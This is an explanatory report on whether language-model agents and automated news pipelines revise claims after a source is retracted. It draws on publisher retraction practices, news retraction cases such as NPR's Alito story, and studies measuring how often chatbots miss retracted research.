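# Whether language-model agents revise claims after a source is retracted, and how errors persist in automated news pipelines

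## Retracted sources and news written by language models

A retraction is a publisher's withdrawal of a news report or research paper, which then no longer counts as support for any claim. By then, others have often used it in their own work, such as a news agency that rewrote it or a fact-checker who cited it. They may need to correct that work, and for a long time human editors and readers had to notice when a correction was needed.

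Language models now summarise the news and answer questions about it, and at about 30 small outlets they write most of it. They take in reports that publishers may later withdraw, and other systems use their output as source material. Whether that output changes after a retraction depends on several separate components, any of which can fail to pass on the correction.

### Models, agents and memory

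A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and the numbers inside it stay fixed once training stops. If a newspaper later withdraws a report that was in that text, the model keeps whatever it learned from the report until somebody trains it again. Newer information can reach the model only through its context, which is the text it reads before it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any accompanying documents.

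Retrieval means fetching documents or stored records to put into that context. Rai, a chatbot from the Philippine news site Rappler, works this way. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), its database holds Rappler's archived stories and is supposed to add new reports every 15 minutes. For several weeks, Rai still missed the latest stories. A chatbot like this can be no more current than its database, so it can miss withdrawals as well as new stories.

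An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as web search, stored memory or messages from other models. Some engineers use the word more narrowly. In *Building effective agents*, Willison reports that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic reserve "agent" for a model that directs its own process and tool use, and use "workflow" for several models run in a predefined pattern. News publishers mostly say "agent" for both.

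A model's context starts out empty in each new session, so developers often give an agent a memory, which is a store of records that outlasts the session. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes such a store as keeping what an agent and its users learn and returning records when they are relevant to a later question. The software usually measures relevance by how closely a record's text matches the question, so a record can match perfectly even when it is out of date.

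A pipeline is a fixed sequence of agents in which each works on the previous one's output. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, built one for journalism tasks, with five stages: task analysis, information gathering, source evaluation, synthesis and formatting. It took exactly 15 steps on each of 50 tasks. They also built a looser team, in which a researcher agent gathers material, a writer agent drafts, and an editor agent can ask for more information or a revision. The team scored 84.7% on accuracy and the pipeline 76.9%. Each design did each task only once, and the accuracy differences among the study's four designs were not statistically significant, so the team's higher score does not establish that having an editor improves accuracy.

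### How an automated newsroom makes a story

A typical news pipeline collects reports, extracts facts from them, writes a story, checks it and publishes it. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) covers only the first two steps. Over one week, its system processed 89 articles found by Google Alerts and extracted 274 items, or about three per article. Each run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents. Once the items are separated from their articles, anyone who wants to act on an article's retraction must first find every item that came from it.

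Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, automates the whole process from gathering news to publishing it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that two agents independently gather news every morning, one using a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI. Automated checks filter what they gather. The system then selects and writes stories under a public editorial charter, and separate AI verifiers fact-check the drafts and can block publication. The publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not select, review or approve stories before publication.

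Two independent gatherers are a sensible precaution against one model's blind spots. They do less to diversify sources, because agents that search separately can still return rewrites of the same original report.

A person plays a larger part at RuntimeWire, a US outlet that the technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026. Merket spotted a disclosure about OpenAI in a live transcript from the Black Hat security conference and fed the transcript into the outlet's system, where agents compared the disclosure with official materials and existing incident records. Merket decided that it was news. RuntimeWire published the first version about six minutes after he entered the transcript, three hours ahead of Wired.

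Larger publishers are trying similar things more cautiously. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes an experiment at Mediahuis, a Belgian group with around 25 titles. The company is building a database of key sources, including parliaments, wire agencies, think tanks and politicians' social media accounts. Commissioning agents with information about each title's audience choose which stories to run. One agent writes, another finds pictures, and legal and fact-checking agents check the result. A human reviews the story and publishes it. Ana Jakimovska, the group's head of AI strategy, spoke of "a set of very simple agents". Schluntz and Zhang would presumably call this a workflow.

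Checks like these miss some errors even at the time of publication. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes how the US news site tried AI for 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite the guardrails. Retractions pose a further problem because the verifiers at Redazione Zero and the fact-checking agent at Mediahuis both work on a draft before publication, when the source may still be in good standing. Mediahuis also plans a monitoring agent for after publication, but its job is to follow public discussion of a story and suggest opinion pieces when the debate becomes polarised, not to recheck the sources.

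### What a retraction takes away

Academic publishing has more formal retraction rules than news does. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, describes retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so seriously flawed that their "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", as quoted in MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*. That is weaker than calling the findings false. Some of COPE's grounds for retraction have little to do with whether a finding is true. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* lists plagiarism, duplicate publication and unverifiable authorship among them. A plagiarised result may be correct, and the original paper is usually still available to support it.

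News outlets also withdraw articles for reasons other than falsehood. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom mishaps with AI, that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against the site's AI policy. The breach gave Crikey a reason to stop vouching for the articles, but it didn't give readers a reason to think their claims were false.

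The logic is simple enough to write down, and Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, do so. Let E₀ be all the evidence at the start and R the part that somebody withdraws. What remains is

E₁ = E₀ \ R,

that is, everything in E₀ except R. Withdrawing a statement Q takes Q off the list and does not put "not Q" on it. Any conclusion now has to stand on E₁ alone. If E₁ still supports the conclusion, it stays; if not, it loses its justification, which leaves open whether it is true. Logicians have long kept the two operations apart. In the theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón and colleagues published in 1985, removing a belief without asserting its negation is "contraction", as distinct from "revision".

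A retraction notice can both withdraw a story as support and identify a particular claim in it as wrong, so the two are easily confused. Under Forkast's *Corrections policy*, the news site retracts a story in the rare case where somebody has proved its "foundational premise" incorrect, and marks the page with an explanation. Readers need that explanation to learn which claim was wrong, because the retraction alone shows only that the story no longer counts as support.

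Corrections, updates and expressions of concern are related to retraction but call for different treatment. A correction is a published change to part of a report that otherwise stands. For journals, the Science Editor summary reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the underlying conclusions and involve no misconduct. Deborah Dwyer, a researcher on accuracy in journalism whom Scolman interviewed in *Correcting the record*, wants newsrooms to say "update" when the information has changed since publication and "correction" only when they got something wrong. Crime reports are the usual problem, because a report of an arrest can be accurate when published and misleading a year later. Journals also publish expressions of concern, which warn readers about an article without withdrawing it while the evidence is still inconclusive.

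Revocation means marking a record stored in software as no longer valid, whether or not anyone deletes it. Many agent-memory systems keep the marked records, a design that Shen and colleagues call "soft revocation", so that people can audit the history and check what the system treated as true on a given date. A publisher's retraction does not revoke a record by itself, because a person or program has to connect the notice to the record. Revocation in these systems also tends to come with a replacement, such as a new company policy that supersedes an old one, while a retraction often comes without one.

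### A factory fire

In a hypothetical case, newspaper A reports that a factory fire killed 12 people and that the owner had been warned about the danger. Agency B rewrites A's report and sends it to its subscribers. Broadcaster C calls the coroner, who confirms the death toll, and runs a short item on the toll alone.

| Outlet | Claims in its report | Where it got them |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper A | 12 dead; the owner had been warned | Its own reporting |
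| Agency B | 12 dead; the owner had been warned | A's report |
| Broadcaster C | 12 dead | The coroner |

An automated news site collects all three reports. Its pipeline extracts the facts, finds that they agree, and publishes a story saying that, according to several news organisations, 12 people died in a fire at a factory whose owner had been warned. Some days later, A retracts its report with a notice that gives no reason.

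Somebody has to decide what should happen to the death toll and the warning, and whether B's report still counts, given that B has retracted nothing. They also have to decide what to do with "several news organisations", a phrase in the automated site's own story that no source wrote. It is a derived claim, meaning a statement that the pipeline produced from its sources. Roughly, the coroner still supports the toll, while the warning has lost its only support, but getting software to reach these conclusions reliably takes much more than the three rows above.

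If A had instead issued a correction changing the toll from 12 to 11, its account of the warning would have stood, and the automated site would have had to resolve a conflict with the coroner's count. If an injured worker had died the following week and the toll had been updated to 13, the first day's reports would still have been accurate as of their date.

B is the difficult part of the example, and reports like B's are common. The count of about 30 AI-native outlets, for instance, appears in Kahn's article on the Nieman Lab website, in the earlier version published by the Reuters Institute, and in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of the Reuters Institute version. A program that counts web pages would find three sources for the figure, but all three trace back to one database, Jindex.ai,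 built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya.

### Where a correction gets lost

A correction must pass through several steps between A's notice and a repaired story on the automated site, and success at one step does not help much if the next one fails.

The system may never see the retraction notice, because the pipeline collected A's report on the day of the fire and nothing prompts it to check the page again. Publishers also differ in how they handle retracted stories. Forkast keeps one online with a label, while the Guardian replaced an article with a line saying it had been removed "for editorial reasons", and software has to handle both. A pipeline like RuntimeWire's can turn a source into a story in minutes, but retraction notices can be slow to appear. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a University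 of Auckland researcher whose work has led to many retractions, complained that journals can take many months to publish a notice after deciding to retract.

Even if the notice reaches the model's context, the model may not reconsider the conclusion properly. It may keep repeating the warning, or it may discard the death toll along with the warning. Park and colleagues tested ten models and found that, on three of the four sets of problems, the models did worse when the original answer was still right than when it needed to change.

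Retracted claims can also persist in an agent's memory. An agent that covered the fire may have stored the sentence "the owner had been warned". Even if somebody revokes that record, the software may still retrieve it as valid months later, because a question about the owner will closely match its wording. Shen and colleagues examined five memory systems and found none that enforced revocation in every case.

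Last, a correction can be lost downstream, in copies that nobody traces. The automated site's story may reach readers, and perhaps other pipelines, that have never dealt with A. At Redazione Zero, readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri personally decides on corrections and withdrawals. According to Abu-Fadel, the site has published four corrections, one of them over a misinterpreted fact-check. But this procedure depends on a reader knowing that something is wrong, and a reader of the factory story could not tell that "several news organisations" included A.

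Under COPE's guidance for journals, as summarized in Science Editor, a systematic review may be a candidate for retraction if its conclusions rely on retracted content. Editors can apply this guidance because systematic reviews list the studies they include.

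## How publishers announce retractions and what software can read

To act on a retraction, a program has to find the notice and identify which of its stored sources the notice concerns. It can usually do both for research papers, because journals give papers and notices permanent identifiers. News publishers mostly write their notices for human readers, who can tell from a sentence or two which story was retracted.

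### Notices and registers for research papers

A retracted paper normally stays online. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes the usual notice as a change to the paper's title, an explanation, and extra markings such as a PDF watermark. Publishers typically put "RETRACTED" in front of the original title.

A program can search for that word, but only on the current page. A copy downloaded before the retraction has neither the new title nor the watermark, and the training data of a model trained on such a copy may not include the notice. The prefix also means that software that matches papers by exact title will fail to connect the retracted version with the one in its records.

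Identifiers are more dependable. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers with an agency, usually Crossref. A publisher can give a retraction notice its own DOI and list the retracted paper's DOI and the type of update in the same record. A program that has the paper's DOI can then query Crossref for updates without interpreting any prose. This works only if the publisher fills in the fields. In 2024 NISO, a US standards organisation for publishers and libraries, issued a recommended practice that asks publishers to label the retracted paper's title, link the paper and the notice to each other, and send the paper's new status to databases. The practice is voluntary and covers how to communicate a retraction, not when to retract.

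Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions, built a database of notices that fills many of the gaps. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and made it public. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, used the copy of 30 October 2026, which had 73,519 records. Removing corrections and expressions of concern and merging records about the same paper left 62,735 retracted papers.

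Each entry has one or more of 111 reason codes, so a program could in principle treat a plagiarised paper differently from one with unreliable data. Each entry also has a type, such as reinstatement, which means that a journal has put the paper back in good standing. Across the ten publishers that Oppenlaender studied, there were 98 reinstatements, 86 of them at Elsevier. That is very few compared with 46,087 retractions, but a program that deletes a source at the first notice could not restore it if the paper were reinstated.

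The database has known gaps. Some of its reason codes record that the date is unknown or that the compilers couldn't access the notice. It also disagrees with other registers. PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, flagged as retracted 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that have a PubMed identifier. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Mohasel Arjomandi compared the October database with PubMed's annual baseline file for 2026, which would miss most of that year's retractions.

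The database's export gives the date of each notice but not the date when the notice entered the database. Suppose a journal dates a notice 10 January and the database adds it in March. A program that checked the database in February could not have found the notice, but an auditor looking at the export a year later would think the program had missed it.

Publishers can also remove a paper, which leaves software with much less to read. ACM, a large computing society, keeps removed works in what it calls a "dark archive", which the public cannot see. Oppenlaender chose Retraction Watch over the publishers' own sites partly because Retraction Watch may still list works that ACM's library no longer shows.

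### What news publishers leave behind

The Star Tribune's *Corrections and clarifications* (2010) is a good example of the traditional newspaper correction. One item corrects "A story on Page A3 Thursday" about a boat collision, which had placed a tour company's operation in Newport, Rhode Island, instead of Newport, Kentucky. Anyone with Thursday's paper could find the story at once, but software would need to know which page of which print edition a web article had appeared on, and many web copies don't record that.

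Online, publishers change or withdraw stories in several ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| What the publisher does | What software can detect | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a correction note | New text on the page | Which sentence was wrong, unless the note repeats it |
| Edits the story silently | A difference from an earlier saved copy | Whether the edit fixed a typo or dropped a claim |
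| Deletes the page | An error code from the server | Whether the publisher withdrew the story or moved it |
| Replaces the story with a notice | A new headline and text at the old address | Whether the claim is wrong or only unsupported, if the notice gives no reason |
| Cancels a story on an agency feed | A status code in the feed | Whether subscribers removed their copies |

In every case but the last, software can detect the change only by rechecking the page. To detect a silent edit, it must also have saved the earlier version.

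News agencies come closest to what Crossref does. An agency that withdraws a story sends its subscribers a "kill" notice, an instruction to stop using the story and take down any copies. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, includes a status field in its story formats, with the values "usable", "withheld" and "canceled". A subscriber's software can act on "canceled" before anyone reads the notice. But the agency sends the status through its feed, so if agency B in the factory example killed its story, a pipeline that had found B's text on a newspaper's public website would not receive the change.

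Publishers can mark up public web pages with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that helps search engines interpret them. Besides its better-known markup for fact-checks, it has a "correction" property, which can hold the text of a correction or a link to one. A publisher could also put a retraction there, but software would have to read the text to tell it from a small fix. It is unclear how many news sites use the property.

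NPR, the US public radio network, quickly retracted a very prominent story on 30 June 2026. At 10:51 a.m. Eastern time, it reported that Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito was retiring. According to the journalism institute Poynter, the reporter had misunderstood an announcement about retirements at the court. NPR replaced the story with an editor's note at 10:57 and corrected it on air at 11:07. Vox and Bloomberg still picked up the story, and Bloomberg sent the news to its financial terminal subscribers. An automated outlet as fast as RuntimeWire could have picked it up too.

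The note was clear that neither Alito nor the court had announced a retirement and that NPR had retracted the story. A language model could have identified the retraction from the note, but this would have been harder for software that reads only the labels attached to the page.

Member stations carry NPR's stories on their own sites. Prairie Public, in North Dakota, carries NPR's *Editor's note* (2026) under a headline that names Alito and includes the word "retracts". The page's canonical address, which search engines use to identify the original, still ends in "samuel-alito-retires". The page type is still "news-story", and none of the descriptive tags marks the story as retracted. KRCU, a station in Missouri, carries the same note under the headline "Editor's note: NPR retracts story", which doesn't identify the retracted story.

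The times are also misleading. Hawaii Public Radio's copy of the NPR note gives its publication time as 4:51 a.m. in Hawaii (10:51 a.m. Eastern), which is when the withdrawn story went up. One field on Prairie Public's page gives the time as 09:51 UTC, but the correct time is 09:51 in Chicago, five hours later. A program that compares times to decide whether its copy predates the retraction could easily reach the wrong answer.

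NPR's internal story number did work. The Prairie Public and KRCU pages share it, and both record a change just before 10:59 Eastern, within two minutes of NPR posting the note. A common publishing system appears to have carried the retraction to the stations automatically. An outlet that rewrites a story in its own words will normally drop the number, so someone then has to notice the retraction and connect it to the rewritten story.

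### The Star Tribune's boat-crash story

A week before NPR's mistake, the Star Tribune, the main Minneapolis newspaper, had retracted a story in a much messier way. On 13 June a boat crashed into the shore of Balsam Lake, Wisconsin, injuring Julie Nelson, an anchor at the local TV station KARE 11, and her husband. On 19 June the paper ran a story about a witness who had helped the couple reach medics. On 22 or 23 June it published another, saying state officials suspected that the husband had been drunk while operating the boat.

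The second story soon disappeared, as FTVLive, a trade site for TV news, noted on 24 June in *The Plot Thickens in the Twin Cities* (2026). The post added that an anchor elsewhere in the city had commented on the matter and then withdrawn the comment. Priesmeyer, who writes about public records on the site By Design, used files from Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources to trace how the article was challenged, how quickly it disappeared and why the paper retracted it in full.

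The paper published a retraction notice under the byline "staff". Glahn (2026) describes it in *Retraction*, a hostile but fairly specific post on the conservative blog Power Line. He writes that the notice concerned quotes and statements that the article had attributed to two officials of the department, and that the paper blamed a "breakdown in the reporting process". Glahn infers that the paper made the quotes up, but a breakdown in reporting could mean other things. He also writes that other outlets had picked up the story but names none, so it is hard to know how far it spread.

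The links in Glahn's post lead to copies on MSN, a portal that republishes the paper's articles. The withdrawn story and the retraction notice had separate pages there, with unrelated identifiers. The story's URL still contains the accusation and Nelson's name. The notice's URL reads "star-tribune-retracts-article-on-boating-accident", with no name, date or original headline. That wording fits the 19 June story about the witness just as well, which the paper never retracted. A program would have to read the full notice to avoid revoking the wrong record.

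Deleting the story did not remove its claims from the web either. Glahn's post attacking the story reprints its headline and opening sentence, along with a reader's screenshot of a deleted social media post that had promoted it. A search for the accusation could therefore return a page that repeats it word for word, and a model would have to read the surrounding text to learn that the paper had withdrawn the story.

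Glahn calls the headline "false", and it may have misdescribed what the officials had said. But the retraction did not settle whether the husband had been drinking. In December prosecutors charged him with two felony counts related to operating while intoxicated and two misdemeanour counts of causing injury while boating under the influence, according to *Husband Charged in Boat Crash That Injured TV Anchor* (Hartley, 2026). The accusation remains unproven.

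A news system that handled this properly would have changed its answer twice. In late June it would have stopped repeating the accusation, without claiming that the husband was sober. In December it would have reported the charges. Hartley's account relies on court documents that the New York Post had seen, so it is support independent of the Star Tribune. The charges do not reinstate the June article, because what it attributed to the two officials is still withdrawn. Schaffstall (2026), in *TV Anchor's Husband Charged After He Allegedly Crashed Boat While Drinking*, reported the charges for Us Weekly on the same day. A program should not count that as a second source unless there is evidence that Us Weekly did more than follow the same court documents.

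### How often people miss a retraction

Human-run retraction systems give a baseline for judging automated ones, and researchers have measured them mainly for academic papers. Their first weakness is that a notice exists only if a publisher decides to issue one. Oppenlaender found that retraction rates ranged from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi, about 80 times as high. The median delay between publication and retraction was weeks at some publishers and years at others.

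Some of that spread must reflect how much bad work each publisher received and how hard it looked for it. ACM has retracted 354 works, and 98.3% of those retractions relate to one incident. None of them is for plagiarism, misconduct or concerns about data, which are among the most common reasons elsewhere. ACM's digital library goes back to 1997, but its first retraction came in 2020, and ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". The lack of a retraction notice on an ACM paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is sound.

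Mohasel Arjomandi found that of 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023, 2.1% cited at least one paper that a journal had retracted by the end of January 2024. That cut-off applies to every paper regardless of its publication date, so an article from 2016 counts even if the journal retracted its source in 2023. The figure therefore doesn't show how often authors overlooked a retraction notice, although the abstract describes the cited work as "already retracted".

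By a stricter measure in the same study, about 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper in a year after its retraction, whether or not the US National Institutes of Health had funded the work. The two figures cover different periods, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but most of the 2.1% probably cited a paper that had not yet been retracted. Their authors were in the same position as the automated site in the factory example and weren't careless.

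Both percentages are shares of all biomedical papers, most of which never cited anything that was later retracted, so neither is a failure rate. A more informative figure comes from a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider, which Mohasel Arjomandi cites. They looked at passages in PubMed Central articles that cited papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% of the passages mentioned the retraction.

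Retractions have some effect on citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. Two years afterwards they received 0.47 times as many, which is still about two citations per paper that year. Many authors evidently learn of the problem, though we can't tell from the fall in citations whether they saw the notice or just heard that the work was bad.

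Repairing work that already relies on a retracted paper seems to be much rarer. The closest thing to a systematic effort is the Feet of Clay Detector, which finds articles that cite retracted papers. Cabanac, who created the tool, has left comments on over 1,700 of these articles, urging readers to reassess them. Mohasel Arjomandi found that between February 2024 and October 2026, journals retracted 0.27% of papers with one retracted reference, compared with 0.035% of papers with none. Much of that difference comes from journals that were retracting many papers at once. Within the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for papers with one retracted reference as for papers with none.

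COPE has guidance on systematic reviews that rely on retracted content. About 1,000 of the reviews in the study cited five or more retracted papers, and journals retracted about one of those reviews. This gives little reason to think that editors routinely go back and check, though it doesn't prove neglect. The count includes reviews of every kind, some may have mentioned the papers only in passing, and a journal may have issued a correction instead.

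These numbers cover scholarly papers and aren't estimates for news. Researchers can calculate them because papers have DOIs and reference lists, and because Retraction Watch spent years compiling notices. News stories rarely have either, and there is no news register of similar scope, so nobody can say what share of published stories rest on withdrawn reports. News organisations can also act far faster than journals, as NPR did. But the writers Hsiao and Schneider studied failed to mention the retraction in about 19 of 20 passages, even though they could have looked up each paper in PubMed. People checking a news story's sources have no equivalent database.

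## What language models know about retracted research

Language models' handling of withdrawn sources has been measured best for research papers, because testers can look up a paper's status and compare it with the model's answer. Researchers have tested both what models learned about retractions in training and what they find by searching. In both kinds of test, mostly run on models from 2024 and 2025, the models often missed the retraction.

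### Retracted papers in training text

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. A search by title and year for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 produced 12,651 matches. In a sample of 150 matches, 145 were correct, so peS2o probably contains about 12,229 of the retracted papers, or nearly one in three. In health and biology, the share was almost half.

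For 115 of the 145 retracted papers checked (79%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. If the same share holds for the rest, the collection contains roughly 9,700 retracted papers with no mention of their retraction.

Gracia wrote down the methods and pass marks before running the study, which makes its failures easy to see. In the first check, the matching rule got 25 of 30 cases right, which was below the pass mark. Gracia kept the rule and measured its error rate on the larger sample, which seems reasonable. A bigger weakness is that one AI model, Claude, made all the judgments, and no person reviewed the ones about retracted papers. If Claude missed some mentions of a retraction, the true share would be lower than 79%.

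Many of these papers may contain true findings. The retraction notices cite plagiarism for 11% of the matched papers and duplicate publication for 10%, and neither makes a finding wrong. They cite errors or unreliable results for 27%, and a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%. Gracia also didn't test whether any model repeats claims from the retracted papers in peS2o.

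A retraction issued after a model's training can reach the model only through its context. A model can also miss a retraction issued before training, because a well-known finding may appear in the paper itself, a preprint, press coverage and dozens of later papers, while the retraction may appear only in one short notice.

Another of Gracia's experiments suggests how much a label can help. It used 59 passages of EU law that officials had corrected, not retracted, after publication. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When Gracia added the date of each version and said which one came from an official correction, those four were right 99 to 100% of the time.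 The labels made the task very easy, but the result shows that the models could use this information when given it and could not work it out from the wording.

### Tests without web access

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models, running offline, the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted papers and asked whether the paper had been retracted. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. The models therefore had about the best chance they could have without a search engine.

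GPT OSS 120B, from OpenAI, wrongly described 82% of the papers as not retracted, compared with 84% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B. All three models missed the same 125 papers and recognised the same 14 as retracted. By chance alone, all three would have recognised fewer than one paper in common. So the models were not simply guessing, but had picked up some information about certain retractions in training, and these tended to be the same ones for each model.

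Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reason it gave was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to doubts about reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the journal retracted it because the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the team made its measurements and processed the data.

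The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often explained a "no" by saying that the text showed no sign of a retraction. A model could have learned about the retraction in training but not used that information, because the question seemed to be only about the text provided. Thelwall acknowledges that other prompts might have given different results.

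Thelwall also measured false alarms, using 34,070 non-retracted papers from eight journals. Given the full text, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Given only the title and abstract, they did so 28 times, or about 0.06%. Nearly half of the recorded full-text runs produced no usable answer, so the models were less dependable than they would seem from these percentages alone.

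Because retractions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would make roughly nine in ten alarms wrong. At Elsevier's rate of about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications, a model that caught 15% of them, the average in Thelwall's test, would give 0.6 correct alarms and about 6 false ones per 10,000 papers. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from different publishers and from famous and ordinary papers, but it supports Thelwall's advice that users can ignore an offline model's claim that a paper has been retracted.

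The false alarms could also look convincing. For one sound mathematics paper, a model wrote a full retraction notice in which it invented everything except the paper's title, including a list of overlapping publications and a reference to COPE's guidelines.

A follow-up test makes it unlikely that the models were spotting flaws serious enough to justify a retraction. Thelwall asked the same models whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. GPT OSS answered yes for 58 to 95% of papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma for at least 97%. In a spot check of 30 papers, Thelwall found only two cases where the criticism described a plausible serious error. Because the models find fault with nearly every paper, they can't identify the retracted ones from content alone.

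The three models did much better when the text labeled a paper as retracted. The set of papers meant to be sound accidentally included three retracted ones, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts.

People rarely ask a language model whether a paper has been retracted. They ask for a summary or an opinion and expect the answer to mention any serious problem. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether a model does this with 217 heavily discussed papers. Journals had retracted about four-fifths of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or other known problems. In September 2024, they sent each title and abstract to GPT-4o-mini 30 times through OpenAI's API, without web search, and asked for a report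 on the paper's quality.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The model gave 73% of the papers an average score between 3 and 4 on a British research-assessment scale, on which 3 means "internationally excellent" and 4 "world leading". The model's training cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after it.

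For two other papers, the team had mistakenly submitted a retraction notice instead of the abstract. These papers' average scores were 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The missing abstracts might have lowered the scores anyway, but the results suggest that the model responded to a retraction notice when its input included one.

In a follow-up test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches.

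| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or likely to be true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were favourable, but that isn't an error rate, because other research may support some of the claims and the team could not check them all. The model was wrong about at least one claim, always affirming that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the species rests on a single forged fossil and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

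The model's answers were more cautious about some health claims. They cast doubt on five of the 61 claims every time, and three of those concerned Covid-19. Its training data probably contained far more public argument about ivermectin, masks and vaccines than about the cheetah, though OpenAI may also have trained it to be cautious about public health. Either way, the doubts seem to have been prompted by the topic rather than the retraction notice.

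### Chatbots and research tools

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, or research tools that search a database of papers. Tests of these products are closer to ordinary use, but several don't record whether a chatbot searched before it answered, so it is hard to tell what caused an error.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They don't report which tools had web search on.

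| Tool | Papers with all five tasks right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic searches without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three lowest-ranked tools are the ones that companies sell specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that lag behind current retraction records. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that the team analysed separately, was fully correct on 2 of 13 papers.

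Getting all five tasks right is a demanding standard. A tool that got each task right 88% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 53% of the time, the same as ChatGPT 5's score. The researchers also marked vague warnings such as "controversial" as wrong, which is strict but sensible, since a reader could take the word to mean that scientists merely disagree about the finding.

The topic searches are harder to interpret because a tool passed whenever the retracted paper didn't appear, even if the tool had failed to find it. When the team later ran the same searches for papers still in good standing, newer versions of the tools found up to 90% of them. Because the versions differed, we can't tell how often the tools in the main test left out a paper because it had been retracted.

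The team asked every question twice. Consensus's rating changed between the two attempts on 19 of 75 questions, while ChatGPT 4's changed on two.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. The right answer was to name the retracted paper and warn that it had been retracted. The researchers did not report whether web search was on.

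ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and gave a warning in 46 of those answers (one passage of the study says 47). Grok 3 did so 69 times and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the chatbots gave a false warning about 20 other papers in good standing, although DeepSeek again invented references for all of them.

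ChatGPT warned about 62% of the retracted papers it used, a far higher share than the offline models recognised in Thelwall's test. Search may account for part of the difference. ChatGPT gave links when answering one batch of the control questions, so it probably searched at least some of the time. But the two studies used different papers and asked different questions, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much search helps.

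Researchers sometimes paste a reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers are retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of this by Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another 50 were papers of his that were still in good standing, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt. The article doesn't give the chatbots' search settings.

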